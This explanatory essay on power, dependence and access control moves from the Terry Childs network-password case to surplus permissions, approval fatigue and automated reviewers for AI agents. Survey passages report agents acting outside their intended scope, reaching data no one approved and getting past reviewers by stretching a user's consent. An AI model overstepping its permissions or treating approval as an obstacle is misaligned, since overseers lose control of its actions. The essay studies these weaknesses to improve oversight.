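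Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the city's telecommunications department. In 2005 the department assigned him to build a fibre-optic network, FiberWAN, after he lobbied to do the work himself rather than leave it to the manufacturer, Cisco. At first other engineers could see the network's configurations, the instructions that make it run, and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, also had the password. Ybanez then spent many months on another project. When he returned in spring 2007, he found that someone had changed the passwords and moved the backup configurations. Childs refused to share the new passwords, and from then on only he could administer the network.

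His manager, Herbert Tong, learned of this that May, when a city department had trouble reaching a database while Childs was away and Ybanez couldn't help. Tong knew it was dangerous. But he was under pressure to finish the network, and he feared that confronting Childs, who was working hard on it, would make him less productive. He hoped to move Childs to another project in six to nine months. Before one long absence, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong gave it back unopened, to prove that he hadn't used them.

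Meanwhile Childs made himself harder to replace. He stored the configurations of the core devices only in memory that a power cut would erase, and he disabled password recovery on the devices in city departments. In February 2008 Tong finally told him to give Ybanez access. Childs refused, and he refused again when Tong asked for the passwords himself. When the department warned of layoffs that spring, Childs told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later said was a joke about his skill.

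On July 9 the department told Childs that it was reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave passwords that didn't work. Police arrested him three days later, and on July 21 he gave the correct ones to the mayor. The network kept running, but for twelve days nobody else could repair it, change it or add a department to it. The city postponed a power shutdown for fear of losing the configurations. It spent $646,000 on consultants to evaluate the network and $220,000 in staff time to regain access. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services, the trial court sentenced him to four years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

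Emerson's two variables explain Tong's behaviour well. He badly wanted the network finished, and he had nobody else who could finish it on time. He had formal authority over Childs, but for nine months he did not dare to use it. But the dependence had a limit. An expert testified that the city could have rebuilt the configurations for $300,000, with an interruption that might have lasted days. Childs also depended on the city for his job and, once the police were involved, for his freedom.

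### Having power and using it

Dependence explains why Tong gave in, but not why Childs refused to share the passwords. In 2007, Tong could not have predicted from dependence alone whether Childs would refuse.

Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, argue that people's attitudes reflect the opportunities in front of them more than their past, and write that "it is opportunity that makes the thief". Mechanic, by contrast, treats willingness to use power as a personal attribute. The San Francisco case supports Mechanic's view. Ybanez had the password in the first months too, and told Childs that he would hand over the access codes if management asked, because they did not belong to him. The comparison is imperfect because Ybanez was the junior of the two and had less to bargain with, but it suggests that opportunity is only part of the explanation.

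The motive can also be unclear afterwards. Prosecutors argued that Childs wanted job security. Childs testified that he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. Some of his caution was reasonable, and three experts agreed that it was unwise to ask for a password over a speakerphone, as the city had done on July 9. The prosecution replied that he had not mentioned security at that meeting, and that he had deposited details of the network's layout in a public library when he applied to copyright it.

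Many people become hard to replace simply by doing useful work that nobody else wanted. The company still has reason to depend on them less, because even an honest assistant can fall ill.

### Making the holder replaceable

Under Emerson's rule, the company could reduce this kind of power in several ways. It could make the result less important, for example by paying suppliers monthly so that a missed Friday matters less. It could give the assistant a better title or more pay, which makes the assistant more dependent on the company. Emerson notes that prestige is popular because the giver gives up little by granting it, but it leaves the company just as dependent on the assistant. The most direct remedy is to find another source for whatever the assistant provides.

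Documentation is the easiest first step. Someone writes down how to run the payments, whom to call at the bank and which suppliers need special handling. But the person who knows all this loses power by writing it down well, and the notes go out of date. Nobody can be sure the notes work until someone else has used them. Tong, for example, never found out whether the passwords in his sealed envelope were correct.

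A trained substitute is more reliable but needs access as well as skill. Ybanez knew the network but could not help in an emergency without the password. A substitute also takes hours to train and is a second person who could misuse the access. Suppose a substitute for the payments assistant costs $4,000 a year and would cut the loss from a sudden departure from $20,000 to $4,000. If the chance of such a departure is 20% a year, the expected saving is $3,200 a year. A manager who counted only departures would decide against the substitute. But she would also have to count what the assistant can demand in the years when nobody leaves, which rarely appears in a budget.

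Having substitutes may not reduce dependence if they act together. Each tobacco workshop had a dozen maintenance workers, but each worker had sole charge of three machines, and Crozier describes strong pressure on members of such groups to take the same position. Emerson treats a group that acts together as a single party. A company with two payments clerks who would refuse the same instruction is about as dependent on them as it would be on a single clerk.

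Rehearsals test whether the notes are adequate and the substitute can do the job. The substitute could run the payments alone four times a year while the assistant is in the building to help if something goes wrong. Compulsory leave has a similar effect. Rehearsals cause some mistakes and delays, and with computer systems they can cause an outage, so they are best held before relations break down. By July 2008, switching the power off to test recovery could have wiped San Francisco's network configurations. Once the city had the passwords back, it took only days to give several engineers access and put a backup on a shared server.

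These precautions are still necessary when the work is automated. FiberWAN ran by itself for twelve days, but the city still depended on the one person who could change it. If a program takes over the payments and only one technician understands how it is set up, the company depends on that technician as it once depended on a clerk.

### If institutions stop needing people

A remedy that protects an employer takes bargaining power away from the employee, and whole populations could lose bargaining power in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human work, that dependence weakens, and institutions may come to neglect people's interests even if no AI system seizes power. In Emerson's terms, AI gives institutions an alternative source of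 what people used to provide.

Many people already have little economic bargaining power and do reasonably well. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich countries spend heavily on them because they have votes, property, legal rights and relatives who care about them. Weber's example of slaves shows that people can be treated terribly even when an economy depends entirely on their work. Both examples suggest that law and political rights matter at least as much as dependence.

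This reply is strong, but it depends on the rights lasting. Pensioners can rely on theirs partly because the people who work in courts, police forces and tax offices expect to grow old themselves, and could refuse an order to stop paying pensions. If software did that work, a government could ignore the law with the consent of fewer people.

Another reply is that replacement is never complete. Crozier's maintenance workers became powerful because almost everything else in the factory was routine, and the people who maintain, supply or approve AI systems might gain influence in the same way. That would protect them but probably not everyone else, since a dozen maintenance workers could have power over a hundred production workers only because the maintenance workers were so few. More hopefully, people might keep ownership and legal control of the systems that replace them, and use AI to press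 their own interests. The main dispute is whether they could keep that control after losing their bargaining power as workers, and neither the factory studies nor the San Francisco case can settle it.

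## Why access is granted and rarely withdrawn

A company that trains a substitute to run the Friday payments must also give the substitute access to them. Granting access usually takes one request and a few minutes, but often nobody withdraws it afterwards. A payments assistant who covered for a colleague for two weeks, for example, may still be able to change suppliers' bank details.

### From the request to the missing removal

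In many organisations, the person who decides who should have access can't change the settings and has to rely on someone who doesn't know who should have it. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) describes this division, based on interviews with 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at five organisations. In the payments example, the manager knows what the assistant's job involves, while an administrator in the IT department controls the accounts. People who want access have a reason to request it, but nobody has the same reason to report that access has become unnecessary.

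The manager may not know which permissions the job requires either. Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited retail and investment banks for *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (2007) and spent three weeks with the security group of one investment bank. The large investment banks had thousands of systems, so a common way to set up a new or transferred employee was to copy the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. The employee could then do the job, but also got the permissions that colleague had accumulated over the years. Some staff had several bosses, which made it unclear who should approve a request. IT departments also tended to give people whatever access they asked for.

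People who change jobs need their new access at once, but their old access doesn't interfere with anyone's work. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of an accounts clerk who keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion so that he can help at busy times. If his new job also lets him delete the records of those cheques, he can steal money and hide the theft. IT staff at the banks joked that they could trace a person's career from their permissions. The researchers also heard of data stores where 50–90% of the people with access no longer needed it, though these were examples from staff, not a systematic count.

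Six of Bauer and colleagues' interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about. One network administrator disabled accounts as soon as he heard that their owners had left. Departments then complained because someone else they had brought in was using the old account. One university avoided part of the problem by linking its swipe cards to the registrar's records, so people who left lost their general access automatically.

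The largest loss in the paper is the $7.2 billion trading loss that the bank Société Générale reported in 2008. An employee had moved from a compliance job, where he monitored trades, to a trading job. He used what he had learned in compliance, and access that nobody had removed, to trade far beyond the bank's limits.

### Temporary access, shared accounts and old keys

Temporary access can last as long as any other kind if nobody sets an end date. One administrator in the same study did set end dates for temporary staff, but managers sometimes forgot to tell him when plans changed, and someone who was still working lost access. That kind of mistake is noticed quickly, whereas nobody notices a two-week grant that is still active after two years.

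Shared accounts are harder to clean up, because the company can't shut out one person without changing the password for everyone. Sinclair and Smith report in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that pressure to grant access fast leads to shared passwords, and that at one financial firm nobody knew who had access to what. They also describe an oil refinery whose rules required a password to enter the control room. Someone had written the password on the door, because in a fire anybody nearby might have to turn things off. Anyone who could read it could therefore get in, although only a few people had official permission. Two university administrators whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed dealt with shared door codes by changing them every term and sending the new ones to the current occupants.

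Programs often log in with access keys, which are long passwords that may never expire. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports the age of such keys at thousands of organisations that use its products. Among user accounts with an active key on Amazon's cloud service, the share whose oldest key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. On Google's service it rose from about 17% to 29%, but on Microsoft's it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%. Important nightly jobs probably still use some of these old keys, which makes people reluctant to change or remove them.

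Connections between programs also remain after they are no longer needed. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes an organisation that investigated a break-in through a sales tool connected to its Salesforce customer database. The organisation found nearly 100 other outside programs connected to the same database. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to former employees.

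### Why nobody removes it

Administrators soon hear when people lack access they need. Investment banks told Sinclair and Smith that their staff complain loudly when technology makes their jobs harder. Nobody complains about surplus access until someone misuses it or makes a mistake with it, perhaps years later.

Suppose the assistant's leftover right to change bank details has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of leading to a $200,000 fraud, an average loss of $200 a year. Removing it takes an administrator half an hour, worth $30. There is also a 10% chance that someone still needs it and the company loses $300 of work before the administrator restores it, which adds another $30 on average. The company should clearly remove it, since removal costs an average of $60 once and saves $200 a year. But the administrator has to do the work and take the angry call if someone still needed it,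 and nobody notices that an unlikely fraud can no longer happen.

Record-keeping also favors granting access over removing it. Most of the administrators whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed kept proof of who had requested each change, typically the e-mail itself, in case of trouble later. They can therefore point to a request if they grant too much, but not if they remove access on their own initiative.

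Removing access is also hard to do well. At the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied, a review of the systems relevant to financial reporting cut most employees' active permissions by 30–50%. Staff had first reviewed their own lists and volunteered to give up 15% of their applications. Many then found they had given up something they used. Some hadn't recognised an application from its description because they knew it only as a green button on the screen. Others discovered that another program depended on the one they had lost. The lists also went out of date quickly, since one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 organisational changes in a few months.

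Staff who lack access may work around the rules instead of complaining, for example by borrowing a password or copying data into a spreadsheet. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012), which collected the experiences of 118 people at one multinational company, notes that access problems often stay invisible to those who make decisions about security. Complaints widen official access, but workarounds also widen access unofficially, so very tight rules can leave staff with more access in practice than moderate rules would.

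Some organisations deliberately give staff more access than they need. Several medical institutions told Sinclair and Smith that they let every clinician see every patient's record, because a delay could be fatal. That seems reasonable for an emergency ward, but the argument is much weaker for access to a supplier's bank details.

This field research comes from a small number of organisations and is more than a decade old. *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013), for example, drew on 52 participants from four companies. Such studies are well suited to explaining how access accumulates, but not to estimating how much surplus access a typical company has.

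### A simple ratchet

Suppose the assistant starts with 12 permissions and needs all of them. Each quarter, new tasks bring 3 more and an administrator removes 1. After *n* quarters the assistant holds:

$$P_n = 12 + (3-1)n$$

An employee who starts with 12 permissions, gains two each quarter and loses none will hold 40 after three and a half years. If an old task ends whenever a new one begins, the job still needs only 12 permissions, and the other 28 are surplus. If the company then copies all 40 to a successor who gains permissions at the same rate, the successor will hold 68 after another three and a half years, even though neither employee asked for anything the work didn't require at the time.

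The total keeps growing because the company removes the same number of permissions however large the surplus gets. It would level off if the company removed a fixed share instead. With 3 permissions becoming unnecessary each quarter, removing a tenth of the surplus every quarter would hold it at about 30, and removing half would hold it at about 6.

### How large the surplus is

Oso and the data-security company Cyera studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications and found that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days (Oso, *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*). A permission counted as used if a worker used it once, so someone who could read a million documents but read only one counted as using that permission. Oso measured use of the data separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

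Much of the 96% of permissions that go unused belongs to people who never opened the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If everyone held the same number of permissions, people would have used less than 1% of the total. The published average of 4% therefore probably reflects a few heavily used applications, or active users who hold fewer permissions than others. For people who actively use an application, 83% unused is a better guide than 96%.

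The surplus isn't new. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) found that the accounts in its customers' clouds used only 2% of their permissions in 2023. Other companies count accounts instead of permissions, which gives very different percentages:

- Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 cloud users, roles and services and found that 99% had excessive permissions, some of them unused for 60 days or more. This doesn't tell us how much excess each one had.
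- Tenable found that 49% of the identities with the most serious excess permissions were dormant, which Information Security Buzz explains as unused for 90 days or more.
- Veza (2025) classed 38% of accounts as dormant. Another measure found 824,000 accounts, or 8%, that had working permissions but no human owner in the personnel records.

All these companies sell security products, and several of them measured their own customers. Oso notes that its sample companies already invest in managing access, so the average company may be worse. The average company could also be better, if companies buy such tools because they know they have a problem. Still, the figures come mostly from account records, not opinions, and the surplus access would be large even if they were off severalfold.

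Some access rights are necessary even though they are rarely used. A right that the assistant needs only for the annual accounts will go unused in most 90-day periods. In San Francisco, an assistant to the network engineer, Childs, would rarely have used the backup password either, but the city badly needed someone other than Childs to have it.

### When software takes over the account

If the company gives the payments program the clerk's login, the program starts with all 40 permissions. The clerk didn't use 28 of them, out of habit, lack of time, fear of dismissal or not knowing they were there. We can't rely on any of these to restrain a program that searches for ways to finish a task. Oso argues that agents will use all the surplus permissions, but its data cover human workers and it labels part of its comparison with agents as illustrative. Even an agent that doesn't explore can do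 damage by mistake. An IT manager quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* described an agent with overly broad permissions that took data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate reports.

Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, thinks this differs from the old problem in more than speed. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he points out that one agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and may create another agent to do part of the job. If the payments program also answers questions from the purchasing department, for example, its account needs access for both departments. Unless something checks who is asking, a buyer could then use the program to read payroll data that only the accounts department should see.

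An agent's access can also grow much as an employee's does. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent permission to read because the task seems harmless, then grant it broader access than it needs when they want it to fix the problems it finds, and move on. Some teams make an agent an administrator to get a trial working and never reduce its access afterwards. Others give several agents the same secret key, which makes it difficult to withdraw access from just one. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), based on a survey of more than 300 security executives, also describes organisations whose agents rely on shared credentials with broad permissions.

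When a program is no longer needed, the personnel department has no departure to process. Veza notes that machine accounts usually last until someone deliberately removes them.

Software should be easier to restrict than an employee in one respect, because an employee may resent losing access. The company can create a new account for the program with only 12 permissions. But the people who rely on it will complain if it stops working. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

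### What companies report about their agents

1Password, which sells password and access tools, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security reports that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access, which keeps working after the task ends. At about four in ten organisations, agents could access data that no one had approved them to use. 1Password also reports that 53% of technical employees gave agents overly permissive access.

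Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers about the authority they give AI. According to Help Net Security, 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular choice.

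Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. According to Lagonsin's *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (2026), they worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without taking that step. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29% reported a measurable effect on the business, or about 19% of the whole sample.

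These surveys are most believable where people describe their own habits, especially unflattering ones. Developers know whether they gave an agent access that doesn't expire, and they have little reason to say they did if they didn't. They can't easily know how much surplus access exists across their company. Answers also depend heavily on a question's wording. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed to see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. Phrases such as "overly permissive" and "outside its intended scope" could cover anything from access to an extra file to a serious leak. All three sponsors also sell security products.

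The surveys are weakest on cause and effect. The Cequence report, as IT Brew quotes it, calls the growing gap between the permissions agents have and those they need "the direct mechanism" behind the 65% figure. That is plausible, but to support it a researcher would at least have to compare companies that restrict their agents with companies that don't. Even then, the more careful companies might report more incidents because they notice more of them.

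## When approval becomes a habit

Surplus access does less harm if a person has to approve each action. Many AI agents pause before acting, show what they are about to do and wait for someone to click "allow". This protects the company only if that person reads the requests, and people read less carefully once they have seen a lot of harmless ones.

Suppose the payments program asks the manager before it updates a record or e-mails a supplier. In the first week she reads every request, and all of them are fine. By the third week she clicks "allow" as soon as the box appears. One busy Friday she clicks "don't ask again" for e-mails to suppliers. She was thinking of reminders about missing invoice numbers, but the program can now also accept a supplier's higher price by e-mail without asking her.

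*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the term *approval fatigue* for fading attention like the manager's. The button she clicked created a *standing allow rule*, which lets every action of a certain kind go ahead without a request. Clicking it was a decision, so the reminders are within the program's mandate, but its power to accept a price is only a de facto permission.

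### From single clicks to broad rules

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. Some tools use past clicks to predict future permissions. If a tired manager approved requests she should have refused, such a tool would learn to approve similar ones.

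Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

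People who tire of such requests often write very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and change files. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. These permissions are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can delete files, send data or change settings. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

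OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python".

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but they may be supervising by interrupting the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, a turn being the work it does after one message from the user. More experienced users did so in about 9%.

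Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Someone who has stopped approving individual actions may still supervise in all of these ways.

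But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A user who is asked to approve each action can object by clicking "deny" and has little need to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the only way to object while the agent is working, so interruptions could rise even if people objected less often overall. Users who interrupt are paying attention, but not necessarily to danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

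Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product at the time started everyone with manual approval. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who stopped using it.

We think the "changed form" interpretation is plausible for programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it. It is much less reassuring for payments, because a manager who watches the program and interrupts when something looks wrong may be too late to stop a bank transfer.

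### How often people stop a dangerous request

In the August data, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, so the first figure doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer, a second model that decides on requests in the user's place, approves about 99% of them, but in tests it refused 90% of the artificial examples in which an agent went too far.

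Testing whether people read permission requests requires planting one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous.

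Only 13.6% of the testers refused. About 17% did so early in a session, falling to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

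A second check helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same things. Adding the testers' approval to the automated review would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The study and the gap are both large, but several features of the study probably made the testers look worse than people at work. The code was unfamiliar and belonged to someone else, so a mistake would not hurt them. Approving without reading may then be a sensible way to finish sooner, as it can be for the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

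Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making automated review the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier test, though, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

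### Automation bias and rare events

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, so it can't explain most of the testers' failures. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. *Automation bias* is a better candidate because it can affect even the first request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes it as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. The paper also mentions anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. Permission requests encourage this because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only has to accept it.

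People are also poor at watching for things that rarely happen. A manager who has seen 500 good requests has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval box, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single bad request among many good ones. The difference is consistent with the idea that rarity weakens attention, but doesn't prove it, because the tasks, people and commands also differed.

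*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. In the study, 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed a visible check in others, and in others passed despite a hidden mistake. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. They were confident in their work in 79% of the cases they missed, so asking a supervisor whether she has checked carefully would reveal little.

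Participants' attention seemed to depend heavily on what had just happened. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax again. But it rests on very few cases, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

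Feedback may have helped for longer. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Over a longer period, supervisors may lose the ability to judge the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this loss of skill alongside automation bias and decision fatigue, and warns that all three can be present well before anything visibly fails. The manager who stopped choosing suppliers two years ago may no longer know which ones would stop delivering if she paid late.

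### Handing approval to a second model

If people approve nearly everything, a company can let a second model do the approving. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, the second model compares each risky action with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, unless it judges that the user authorised them. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

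OpenAI gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions under its own system. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a closed-off workspace and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

This arrangement has quickly become normal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless the user or company has chosen another mode.

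Boredom doesn't affect a second model reviewing the agent's actions, and its job is narrower than the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer doesn't have to complete the agent's task, and a company can test and improve it separately.

But the reviewer now holds de facto authority. The manager wants it to approve what she would have approved, yet it can approve anything the agent proposes, and she will rarely see the decision. If auto mode was already on when she started, she may never have chosen to give it that power. The engineers who write its instructions also decide for all its users what counts as dangerous. If the reviewer has a blind spot, it can make the same mistake in every company that uses it, whereas thousands of inattentive managers would miss different things.

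The reviewer can also treat earlier consent as covering a larger action. Anthropic tested its system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

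In the payments job, the manager might tell the program to "clear up the duplicate invoices". The program then proposes deleting a supplier's entire payment history, and the reviewer counts the manager's instruction as permission. A "don't ask again" button stretches a narrow consent in much the same way, but the manager has to click it, whereas here the reviewer only reads the wider permission into her words.

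Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI says its reviewer does not guarantee security. Automated review is clearly an improvement for a user who would otherwise switch all checks off, but it may be worse for one who actually reads each request.

### Approvals that people still read

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when the important requests arrived. This result follows from the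 assumed fatigue, so it shows that more requests can make a system less safe but doesn't establish the best number of requests. The performance of Anthropic's testers suggests that real reviewers are well below perfect reliability even at the start.

Fewer approval requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

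The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They each saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 in the other group, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40%. Even counting the actions their rules blocked automatically, they stopped only 40% of excessive actions, while the other group stopped 60%. Both groups felt equally in control. Yan can't tell why the rule-setters approved more, but setting rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every excessive action involving it without stopping any required work, but only 10 of 35 people chose that rule.

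The content of a request seems to matter as well as its frequency. People rejected 39% of plans, which strongly suggests that they read them. A plan also concerns the choices users tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message sets off about ten actions on average, so one plan can replace several requests. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan. The company also needs a check that the agent keeps to the plan.

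Requests can also state the result of an action instead of only naming it. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a short request would not reveal the problem. Their alternative request repeats the user's limit and states that the file came from the raw rows.

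Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the ordinary approval box, 32.5% with a full log of events and 24% with the statement of consequences. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain over the log could be due to chance. Decisions also took longer, about 33 seconds instead of 16, and people refused slightly more legitimate requests. A manager who received half as many requests would spend about the same total time on them.

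More detail doesn't always help. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long record of an agent's steps, and seeing the steps sometimes gave them a reason to trust the agent too much.

A company can ask for approval only when nobody can undo an action. This could leave people with few requests to review. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service appeared irreversible, by a model's estimate. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request show whether and how the user could reverse the action.

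The payments program could then enter invoices and draft e-mails without approval, and wait for the manager only before money leaves the company. Someone still has to work out which steps are irreversible. A change to a supplier's bank details looks harmless because the manager can change them back, but that won't recover Friday's payment if it has already gone to the new account.

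## How separate permissions combine into wider power

Some risks appear only when several harmless permissions combine, so even a careful manager can miss them by judging requests one at a time. Suppose the payments assistant can read a shared accounts folder because suppliers' statements arrive there. A reporting program can read the payroll file, and it can also write to the accounts folder because the finance director likes to find the monthly cost report there. Each permission has a good reason, and nobody has given the assistant access to payroll. But if the reporting program ever writes salaries to the folder, the assistant can read them.

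### Drawing the permissions as a graph

Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, worked out exactly when information can travel like this. They draw a system as a *protection graph*, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is either a *subject*, which can act, such as a person or a running program, or an *object*, which can't, such as a file. Each arrow carries at least one of four rights. A *read* right lets a subject see what the other point contains, and a *write* right lets the subject change it. A *take* right lets the subject copy for itself any right the other point holds, and a *grant* right lets the subject give the other point any of its own rights.

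In a *de jure* transfer, the recipient uses a direct right to read the information. For example, if the assistant had a take right over the reporting program, it could copy the program's right to read payroll and then open the file. The access system would list the copied right among the assistant's permissions. A *de facto* transfer needs no such right, but it usually needs someone else's help. The program copies salaries to the folder and the assistant reads them there, so no list of permissions connects the assistant with payroll.

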